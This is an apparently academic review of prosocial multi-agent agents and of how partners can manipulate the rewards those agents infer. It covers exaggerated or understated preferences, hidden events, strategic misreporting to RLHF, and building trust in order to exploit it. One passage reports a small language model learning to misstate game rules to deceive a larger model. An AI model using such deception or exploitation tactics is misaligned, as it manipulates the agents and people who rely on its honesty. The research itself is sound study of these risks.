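Suppose a prosocial agent divides ten apples between itself and a partner. Each apple is worth 1 to each of them, but the agent has to infer what an apple is worth to the partner. The table shows how many apples the partner receives from a shared-reward agent with $w = 0.8$ and from an inequity-averse agent with $\beta = 0.8$.

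| Apparent value of an apple to the partner | From the shared-reward agent | From the inequity-averse agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6.67 |
| 1 (true value) | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 4 |

If an apple seems to be worth $v$ to the partner, giving it away lowers the shared-reward agent's own reward by 1 and adds $0.8v$ to its social term. The agent therefore gives away all its apples if $v$ is above 1.25 and none if $v$ is lower. The inequity-averse agent tries to make the two rewards equal, so it gives away $x$ apples such that $10 - x = vx$, or $x = 10/(1+v)$.

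The partner should therefore exaggerate how much it values apples when dealing with the shared-reward agent, and understate it when dealing with the inequity-averse one. The inequity-averse agent would give an honest partner 5 apples out of concern for it, and a deceptive partner 1.67 more.

A partner can also understate its value for apples too much. Each apple that the inequity-averse agent gives away appears to reduce its lead by $1+v$, so giving is worthwhile only if $\beta(1+v)$ is more than 1. A partner that appears to value apples at 0.5 therefore receives some only if $\beta$ is above 2/3. If $\beta$ were 0.6, the agent would keep all ten apples, although it would have given an honest partner five. The partner does best by appearing to value apples just enough for the agent to keep sharing, and it then receives almost $10\beta$ apples. That is nearly 6 apples at $\beta = 0.6$ and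 nearly 9 at $\beta = 0.9$, so the potential gain from lying increases with the agent's aversion to being ahead.

Guessing the wrong preference can also cause large losses. If the shared-reward agent had a weight of 1.2, it would give all ten apples to an honest partner but none to one that appeared to value apples at 0.5. Under the newer form of social value orientation, a partner benefits from exaggerating its preference if the exaggeration is large enough. Under the older form, it benefits from understating its preference if the target is 45 degrees and the penalty is strong.

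These lies have the same effect as accidental scale errors, except that the partner chooses their direction and size. The score proposed by Demir and colleagues would remove the scale, but a partner could manipulate the range of its reward trace instead. Suppose the trace has ranged from 0 to 10 and now stands at 5, for a score of 0.5. If a good spell raises the trace to 20, the score will be 0.25 when the trace returns to 5, and the partner will look worse off than before to an inequity-averse agent.

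### What it costs to act

A partner usually has to make choices that are bad for itself to mislead an agent that infers rewards from behaviour. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to the partner, and the agent estimates this value from how far the partner will walk to get one. To make an apple seem worth 1.5, the partner has to take a walk that lowers its reward by 1.5, for a net loss of 0.5. To make an apple seem worth 0.5, the partner has to pass up one that it could reach by a walk that lowers its reward by only 0.5, so it misses a net gain of 0.5.

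In the apple division, understatement gains 1.67, so it is worthwhile only if it convinces the inequity-averse agent after three such choices or fewer. Exaggerating to the shared-reward agent gains 10, so it would be worthwhile even if convincing that agent took as many as 19 choices. An agent can make deception less rewarding by requiring more evidence, but it will then be slower to help an honest partner.

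Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated this kind of acting. A buyer first chooses between an apple and an orange at different distances, and the distance to the chosen fruit is subtracted from its value to the buyer. A seller observes the choice, infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer buys one of the fruits. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

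A simplified version, in which buyers never choose at random, shows why a buyer benefits from deceiving the seller. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. An honest buyer takes the orange and gains 0.5. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer and charges 9, so the buyer gains only another 0.5.

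A deceptive buyer takes the apple and loses 0.5. The seller can infer from this choice only that the apple is worth more than 1. If all remaining values are equally likely, the seller earns most by charging 5.25 for the apple and 4.75 for the orange. The buyer then gains 4.75 from the orange, for a total gain of 4.25 instead of 1.

In the simulations, buyers that could predict the seller's inference learned to mislead it by choosing the fruit they liked less when that fruit was close by. A more sophisticated seller expected this deception, so it ignored the choice of a nearby fruit and treated the choice of a distant one as strong evidence of the buyer's preference. Even a buyer that anticipated this scepticism could then gain little from deception.

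The seller was selfish and used the estimate to charge more, so these results don't show how a prosocial agent would fare. A prosocial agent that copied the sceptical seller would ignore some real signs of need because those signs are easy to fake. Alon and colleagues note that in a related repeated game, agents that wrongly expected sophisticated opponents stopped trusting each other and lost reward.

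In the repeated Ultimatum Game in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a selfish sender can gain by making offers that seem random, as if it had no preferences. The receiver infers from the offers what kind of sender it is facing. If the sender seems to be maximising its own payoff, the receiver rejects low offers to push later ones up. But it accepts any offer from a sender that seems to act at random, because rejection can't influence such a sender.

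Other work studies how best to mislead an observer. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) hides a decision-maker's strategy by having it deliberately choose worse actions. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) constructs an "anti-reward", a false reward function that leads to behaviour as different as possible from the agent's best policy. In both, the deceiver gives up some reward for secrecy. A partner that wants help has a harder task, because it has to create a particular false impression rather than just hide its preferences.

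In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try to learn them from its responses, much as a prosocial agent might learn a partner's rewards before settling on a policy. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) shows that the follower can mislead the leader by consistently behaving as if it had different payoffs. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that a follower can always compute the most profitable false payoffs in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. However, the follower has to keep behaving as if the false payoffs were real, which limits what it can gain.

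### Hidden events and false displays

A partner can exploit an agent that relies on self-projection by hiding the events that produce reward. If the partner eats some apples out of sight, it will look poorer than it is, and an inequity-averse agent will leave it more. The only downside for the partner is the detour. Putting on an act, such as walking farther to get an apple, doesn't fool the agent, because its estimate doesn't depend on how far the partner walked. Hiding apples from a shared-reward agent would usually backfire, since the agent would see less benefit in helping.

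A partner can also exploit the estimate if its rewards differ from the observer's. In Commons Harvest, a self-projecting observer infers that any agent hit by a beam has lost 50 reward. A partner that didn't receive this penalty could let itself be hit and appear badly off while losing little.

Mohamed and colleagues give agents one another's actual transitions during training, so a partner can't hide an event or misreport what it sees. Outside a simulator, an agent that relied on a partner's own account of its observations could be deceived in either way. Their main experiments also don't include a selfish or deceptive partner among the prosocial agents.

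Displayed states may be the easiest to fake. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the Partner's expression always reflects its energy, so it can't look hungry when it is well fed. If it could choose its expression, it could show hunger without any direct penalty, and a Possessor whose reward depends on the Partner's condition would keep passing it food. The Partner would gain little from this once its energy reached the set point, because more food would then move it away from its ideal level. A partner that could store or sell the extra food would not have this reason to stop.

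### Misreported preferences

An agent could ask others about their preferences instead of inferring them, but this makes lying easier. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a formal analysis of this problem for a shared-reward agent. In it, a learner estimates several people's reward functions from their stated preferences between pairs of outcomes, then looks for the policy with the highest average reward.

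A single dishonest person can provably make the policy learned by one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In one example, this person disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for $k$ people achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory to show that such a method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options, both of which can be very bad for the group.

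They therefore propose an only approximately strategyproof method that combines cautious estimates with the median of people's reward weights instead of the mean. If four people give a feature a weight of 1 and a fifth claims a weight of 11, the mean is 3 but the median is still 1. Under additional assumptions, the incentive to lie shrinks as the amount of data grows. But a prosocial agent that uses the median would also ignore the fifth person if that person's need were real.

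Lying can also carry a penalty. In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, by Li and Qiu (2026), a planner gives scarce items to the people who seem to deserve them most. A person whose true level of merit or need is $\theta$ can display a higher level $s$ with a penalty of $\eta(s-\theta)$, or a lower level with no penalty. If an item is worth 1 and $\eta = 0.5$, it is worth exaggerating by up to 2 to be certain of getting one.

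Understatement has a downside in some settings, because what counts as exaggeration depends on what qualifies an agent for the item. Li and Qiu mention applicants for public housing who conceal income and assets, understating their wealth to exaggerate their need.

Li and Qiu find that a planner should sometimes choose at random among people with similar claims, even though this ignores real differences between them. Small exaggerations then bring no advantage, so people stop spending effort on them. A prosocial agent might similarly protect itself by ignoring small differences in the rewards it infers for others.

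Even knowing an agent's true reward doesn't help if its owner chose that reward strategically. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study people who report their payoffs to learning agents that then play against each other. In one example, two firms each decide how much to produce. Each unit costs 1/2 to make and sells for 1 minus the total quantity produced. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each earns 1/36.

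If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, the agent produces more, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The dishonest firm's profit, calculated with its true cost, rises to 1/32, while its rival's falls to 1/64. But the rival has the same incentive to lie. When each firm makes its best response to the other's lie, both report a cost of 2/5 and earn only 1/50.

Neither agent in this example cares about the other or tries to infer its payoffs. The lie works by changing what the dishonest firm's agent does. A prosocial agent would find this lie especially hard to detect, because the firm's agent actually maximises the false payoff. Inverse reinforcement learning could at best recover that false payoff, and a true-reward agent would be given it directly.

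### Can agents learn to deceive?

Agents can learn to make false claims about value without being programmed to lie. In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to maximise its own reward in Trust-and-Split. It played against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap between their rewards grew.

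In some conversations, the small model misstated which hand had won. For example, when it had scissors and its opponent had rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its opponent should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims, although it could have rejected them by applying the rules. Piche and colleagues saw similar exploitation of GPT-5 nano, but in only one training run. They also trained models that retaliated against greedy partners, and these were much harder to exploit.

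GPT-OSS-120B had no built-in social preference, so the experiment doesn't show that a lie changed how much a prosocial agent believed its partner would benefit. The model may have misapplied the rules or deferred to a confident claim. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models may not accept such an obvious mistake.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a partner can benefit by manipulating the rewards that a prosocial agent infers. One could train a selfish partner against a fixed prosocial agent that knows the partner's true rewards, then train another against the same agent working from inferred rewards. The first partner's gains would measure how much a partner can exploit the agent's unconditional concern. Any additional gains by the second would come from the estimate, but some might be due to accidental errors rather than manipulation. To measure the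 effect of those errors, one could pair the first partner, without further training, with the agent that infers rewards, since this partner would have had no reason to learn to deceive it.

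## Making concern for others depend on how they behave

A prosocial agent could also protect itself from exploitation by estimating how its partners treat others and caring less about those that treat others badly. Mohamed and colleagues' agents don't do this. With shared reward, they give the same weight to a neighbour that cleans the river and to one that never does. Villin and Dimitrakakis infer an agent's altruism by watching it in several groups, but the agents below must judge a partner while dealing with it.

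### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that cares about other players to the extent that it believes they care about others in the same way. This agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, chooses the action with the highest utility

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j\neq i} B_{ij}\,R_j .$$

$R_i$ is the Bayesian Reciprocator's own payoff, $R_j$ is player $j$'s payoff, and $B_{ij}$ is the agent's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that $j$ has this same utility function. The agent values $j$'s payoff as much as its own when $B_{ij}$ is 1 and ignores it when $B_{ij}$ is 0. Only the part of the utility function that concerns other players' welfare is meant to match, so two Bayesian Reciprocators can have different tastes.

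The agent knows what every option would pay each player, and has to infer only what the others care about. It starts with a list of possible types. In the basic version these are another Bayesian Reciprocator, a selfish player that counts only its own payoff, and an altruist that counts everyone's payoff equally. It gives the first type a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally. After player $j$ takes action $a$ in game $G$, it updates the probability of each type $U$:

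$$B_{ij}^{\text{new}}(U) \;\propto\; P(a \mid U, G, B_{ji})\; B_{ij}^{\text{old}}(U).$$

The first factor is the probability that a player of type $U$ would have taken that action. It depends on $B_{ji}$, $j$'s belief about $i$, because a Bayesian Reciprocator does not help a player it believes is selfish.

Suppose Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3 or keep her money, and players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator and knows nothing about Alice. If Alice is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, giving is worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$ to her, so she intends to give. An altruist also intends to give, while a selfish player intends to keep the money.

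If Alice keeps, Bob multiplies each type's prior probability by that type's probability of keeping. This gives $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$ for a Bayesian Reciprocator, $0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.0125$ for an altruist and $0.25 \times 0.95 = 0.2375$ for a selfish player. Dividing by their sum, 0.275, gives posterior probabilities of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.86. Giving up 1 so that Alice gets 3 is now worth $-1 + 0.09 \times 3 = -0.73$ to Bob, so he keeps on his turn.

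The same action leads to a different conclusion if Bob kept first, perhaps by mistake. A Bayesian Reciprocator would then keep in return, while an altruist would still give.

| Alice's type | Prior | She keeps | She gives | She keeps after Bob kept | She gives after Bob kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reciprocator | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Altruist | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
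| Selfish | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Bob can't see what Alice believes about him, and modelling her model of his model of her could go on forever. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having Bob work out what an outsider would believe after seeing everything he and Alice have both seen. This works only if they did see the same things.

### Evolution with noise and varied games

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated evolution with a population of ten players. A randomly chosen player copies another player's type, and successful players are more likely to be copied. Occasionally, the chosen player switches to a random type instead. Over many repetitions, types that earn more become more common.

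A program draws a new set of options for each decision, so the players never face the same one twice. One player can either do nothing or give a benefit to another. The giver loses an average of 1, and sometimes nothing, while the receiver gains an average of 5 more than the giver loses.

When 2.5% of actions went wrong, Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type if each pair met three or more times, and selfish players were the most common if pairs met only once or twice. With nine meetings per pair, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players at any error rate below 30%. They usually recognised a selfish partner within a few meetings, but took longer to tell an altruist from another Reciprocator, since both start by giving.

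Players that never met the same partner twice could still cooperate if they watched one another. In this setting, Bayesian Reciprocators tolerated an action error rate of more than 20%, but selfish players took over once players misperceived 7.5% of actions. Misperception does more damage because players end up with different beliefs while each assumes that the others saw what it saw.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator also competed with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down once the error rate passed 10%. The Bayesian Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate, because it gives little weight to one defection after a long record of cooperation.

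These results are strong, but the agent's list of possible types contained every type in the population, an advantage it would lack among strangers.

### LASE

In an earlier method called LASE, agents learn by reinforcement and give away part of their reward. Kong and colleagues scale each gift by a "social relationship", an estimate of how much the other agent has just helped:

$$w^{ij} = \frac{Q^i(o^i,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \hat\pi^j(a')\,Q^i\big(o^i,(\mathbf{a}^{-j},a')\big)}{(N-1)\,(Q^i_{\max}-Q^i_{\min})}.$$

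$Q^i(o^i,\mathbf{a})$ is the return that agent $i$ expects for itself, given its observation and everyone's actions. The sum is a counterfactual baseline, the return that $i$ would expect if $j$ acted as predicted and the other actions stayed the same. Here $\hat\pi^j(a')$ is the predicted probability that $j$ takes action $a'$. The denominator contains the difference between $j$'s best and worst actions for $i$. Agent $i$ gives $j$ a share $w^{ij}$ of its reward if $w^{ij}$ is positive, and nothing if it is negative.

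Suppose there are two agents, $i$ and $j$, and $i$ expects a return of 10 if $j$ cleans the river and 4 if $j$ eats. If $i$ gave cleaning a probability of 25%, the baseline is 5.5, and $j$ receives $(10-5.5)/6 = 75\%$ of $i$'s reward for cleaning. If $i$ gave cleaning a probability of 90%, the share is only 10%.

LASE therefore gives gifts for behaviour that is better than expected, which limits how much cooperation it can produce. Kong and colleagues tested it in a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.2 for defecting alone and −0.2 for cooperating alone. Two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time. For these rewards, the paper's simplified learning equations settle at 83% cooperation. If cooperation became certain, the gifts would stop and defecting would again yield 0.2 more than cooperating.

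The predictions come from the perspective-taking network, which puts $i$ in $j$'s place. In a small four-agent Clean Up, LASE played with one agent that always cleaned, one that always tried to eat and one that acted at random. LASE gave the most to the cleaner and the least to the eater. The cleaner's behaviour was easy to predict, but it may have kept receiving gifts because the network learns from LASE's own rewards and so may keep predicting that others would rather eat.

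Kong and colleagues also put one LASE agent among three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to clean, while LASE and the other two ate. An agent trained to maximise the group's total reward raised that total by a similar amount, but did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

A partner might still exploit the gifts by being unpredictable. Suppose it has two options, helping or not helping, and helps with probability $p$. If LASE's predictions were accurate, the partner would receive a share of $1-p$ each time it helped, or $p(1-p)$ on average. This average is highest when the partner helps only half the time.

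### Tit-for-tat over many steps

Tit-for-tat needs moves that clearly count as cooperating or defecting, which games such as Coins and Clean Up don't have. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, therefore train two policies in advance, one that maximises the sum of both players' rewards and one that is selfish. During play, the agent follows the cooperative policy and tracks the total its partner has gained by departing from that policy. If the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then cooperates again.

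This method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, uses the partner's true rewards twice. The agent trains its cooperative policy on them, and later simulates the game with and without the partner's departure from that policy to compare what the partner would earn.

In the game Coins, an agent that always cooperated averaged −56 against a defector, which earned 109. An approximate tit-for-tat agent averaged −14 against a defector, which earned only 32. A cooperative partner earned 65 with the tit-for-tat agent, so partners did better by cooperating. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner against this agent, the learner came to cooperate. But because the agent always returns to cooperation, a permanent defector can exploit it again after every punishment.

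Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, simplified how an agent judges its partner. Their agent cooperates as long as its own total reward stays above a threshold between what it would earn with a cooperator and what it would earn with a defector. The cooperative policy learns from both players' rewards, but after training the agent doesn't need to see its partner's actions or rewards.

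*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) instead gives an agent a bonus for treating its partner as the partner has treated it. The agent, called a Reciprocator, keeps a balance of how much the partner has raised or lowered the agent's expected return, minus the agent's own effect on the partner's. The bonus for an action is this balance multiplied by the action's effect on the partner's expected return. With a balance of 2, an action that raises the partner's expected return by 0.5 earns a bonus of 1, as does an action that lowers it by 0.5 when the balance is −2.

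In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. A Reciprocator and a selfish learner averaged −1.03 and −1.06, close to full cooperation. MFOS, a method that practises on its opponents through many training runs, averaged −0.65 when it played a selfish learner, which averaged −1.88. It averaged only −0.98 when it played a Reciprocator, which averaged −1.06. Zhou and colleagues assume that every agent sees everyone's rewards.

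The table compares what the methods need.

| Method | What it infers about the partner | What it observes in play | What it must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reciprocator | Which type of player it is | Actions | Everyone's payoffs, the possible types and the error rate |
| LASE | How much its action helped | Actions and own rewards | Nothing about others' rewards, but it needs a way to transfer its own |
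| Approximate tit-for-tat | How much it gained by not cooperating | Actions and the state of the game | The partner's reward function and a simulator |
| Consequentialist cooperation | Whether it is cooperating overall | Own rewards | The partner's rewards during training |
| Reciprocators | How much it helped or harmed the agent | Actions and everyone's rewards | Nothing more, since it sees the true rewards |

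Only LASE does without others' true rewards throughout, and it manages this by leaving out how well its partner is doing.

### The price of misjudging a cooperator

An agent that stops helping defectors will sometimes stop helping cooperators by mistake. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested an extreme case, an agent that turns selfish forever the first time its partner departs from the moves it expects. In Coins, two such agents earned 2 each, the same as two defectors. Separately trained cooperators don't make exactly the same moves, so each agent soon mistook the other for a defector. Two approximate tit-for-tat agents earned 63 each, because they judged a departure by how much the partner gained from it.

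Two unconditional cooperators earned 68 points each, so compared with unconditional cooperation, approximate tit-for-tat earns 5 points less when paired with an agent like itself and 42 more against a defector. If an agent meets only defectors and agents like itself, approximate tit-for-tat earns more than unconditional cooperation once defectors make up about 11% of its partners.

An outcome-based agent can also mistake bad luck for bad treatment. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested theirs in a version of the video game Pong where scoring a point earns 1 and makes the other player lose 2. The agent protected itself well. In a riskier version, the other player loses 20 points 10% of the time and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, but in games of 1,000 steps the agent often detected a defector too late, and partners did better by defecting. A stricter threshold would catch defectors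 sooner but would also punish more cooperators for bad luck.

LASE's estimates of its social relationships also become less reliable when it has to infer its partner's observations. In a two-player version of Coins, their standard deviation was 0.19, compared with 0.05 when Kong and colleagues gave LASE the partner's real observations.

The Bayesian Reciprocator can recover from a single mistake. Suppose Alice and Bob both have this utility function and take turns choosing whether to give or keep, and Alice keeps by accident on her first turn. Bob's belief in her falls to 0.09, and he keeps. Alice understands why, so her belief in him rises to 0.66 and she gives on her next turn. Bob's belief then returns to exactly 0.5, and he starts giving again.

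If two Bayesian Reciprocators choose at the same time and both keep by accident in the first round, each one's belief that the other is a Bayesian Reciprocator falls to 0.09. Giving requires a belief above one third, so both keep from then on. Further keeping provides no evidence either way, because each player expects it from a Bayesian Reciprocator and a selfish player alike. A later gift doesn't help, since it looks like an accident or the act of an altruist. By direct calculation, neither belief can rise above 0.1 as long as the payoffs stay the same.

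With error rates of 5%, this happens to one pair in 400. The pair can recover if their games vary. When a gift is free, a Bayesian Reciprocator gives even if its belief in its partner is slight, while a selfish player chooses at random because it is indifferent. After a long withdrawal, three free gifts would therefore raise a partner's belief from about 0.1 to 0.4.

Agents that must estimate each other's rewards would misjudge each other more often. Suppose Alice wrongly infers that her gift is worth only 1.5 to Bob instead of 3. Giving then seems worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$ to her, so she keeps the gift. Bob knows that it is worth 3 to him, so he mistakenly assigns a probability of 0.86 to her being selfish. Alice's mistake resembles misperception, the kind of noise that the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated least, because the two players no longer base their judgements on the same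 information. Unlike the random misperceptions in the simulations, a mistake like hers could recur at every meeting.

Conditional help can also fade while the other agent is still cooperating. In some experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a selfish learner's cooperation became so predictable that it no longer counted as a change in the Reciprocator's expected return. The bonus for reciprocating shrank, the Reciprocator began to defect, and the selfish learner then defected too. The bonus grew again, cooperation returned, and the cycle repeated.

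### Building trust in order to exploit it

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player can't fake the behaviour of a Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting it, and that a Reciprocator would soon detect a cheat. The argument holds for a player that imitates one forever, since it cooperates as much as a real one would, but a patient exploiter needs to imitate one only for a while before exploiting its partner.

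Suppose an exploiter and a Bayesian Reciprocator play nine rounds, and in each round both decide simultaneously whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. With a 5% error rate, each gift from the exploiter multiplies the Reciprocator's odds that the exploiter isn't selfish by 19, and each refusal divides them by 19. The exploiter gives four times and then refuses five times. The Reciprocator gives in all nine rounds, because the first four refusals only bring its belief back to the initial 0.5. If neither makes a mistake, the exploiter earns $4 \times 2 + 5 \times 3 = 23$, compared with 18 for cooperating every time, and the Reciprocator earns 3 instead of 18.

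An exploiter could earn trust with small gifts and then refuse when more is at stake. This is possible because the tolerance that protects long-standing partners from accidents also protects the exploiter, and because the size of a gift doesn't affect the update, as long as a selfish player would refuse to make it.

Conditional concern still limits the damage. In the example, the partner ends with 3, while an unconditional altruist facing a player that never gives would end with −9. Exploitation is also most advantageous near the end of a relationship. A player that had used up its credit could regain it by giving once while receiving nothing, then refuse once while its partner gives, but it would gain 2 over those two rounds, compared with 4 from cooperation.

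Adding exploiters to the list of possible types might help, but an agent that sees only good behaviour will be slow to tell them from honest partners. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), a trusting reciprocator cooperates 90% of the time and a trusting exploiter 70%. If an agent knows that its partner is trusting and considers these two types equally likely, it needs nine cooperative responses in a row to become 90% sure that the partner is a reciprocator. It also knows these percentages in advance, which it wouldn't with a stranger.

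An opponent can learn to exploit an adaptive agent by training against it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), researchers fixed the parameters of an agent that adjusts to its partner during play, then trained a new agent only against it. The new agent learned to force the fixed one to cooperate on unfair terms. When two agents trained this way then learned against each other, they moved towards cooperation. An agent whose parameters stay fixed after deployment may therefore be easier to exploit than one that keeps learning.

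### Concern or repayment

A selfish agent can also help only those who help it, so conditional help alone isn't evidence of concern for others. The Bayesian Reciprocator, however, still gives in its last meeting with a partner, when a selfish agent would stop because it could get nothing back. It does so because its utility includes the partner's payoff and no forecast of future favours. How much it cares about that payoff depends on its belief about the partner.

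However, it cares only about players that share its own condition for caring. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator". In the earlier example, Alice gave even though Bob had kept by mistake, which made her look like an altruist. Bob's weight on her payoff fell from 0.5 to 0.09, so he would stop giving to her and treat the most generous player almost as he treats a selfish one. COOPER, an agent from *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), showed a milder form of this pattern, cooperating slightly less with unconditional cooperators than with partners that demanded a good reputation.

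A designer could have the Bayesian Reciprocator also count the probability that a partner is an altruist towards the weight it gives that partner's payoff. Bob would then give Alice's payoff a weight of 0.95 and keep giving. This might weaken the Bayesian Reciprocator's evolutionary advantage, since altruists could spread among such players and selfish players could then exploit the altruists.

LASE is closer to repayment, because its partner's reward affects what it maximises only if the partner sends gifts back. The Partner in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game couldn't act at all, so it could never do better than LASE's baseline, and LASE would give it nothing. A Bayesian Reciprocator would never see evidence against such a partner, so its belief would stay at 0.5 and it would give whenever the partner gained more than twice what the Reciprocator gave up.

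Agents could also keep a minimum weight on everyone's reward. With a minimum of 0.2, an agent would help even a partner it knew to be selfish if the partner gained more than five times what the agent gave up. For example, it would give up 1 unit of reward if the partner gained 6, but not if the partner gained only 3. This would preserve help in emergencies and stop the steady small favours that exploiters rely on, although a partner that could exaggerate its need would still get more than it should.
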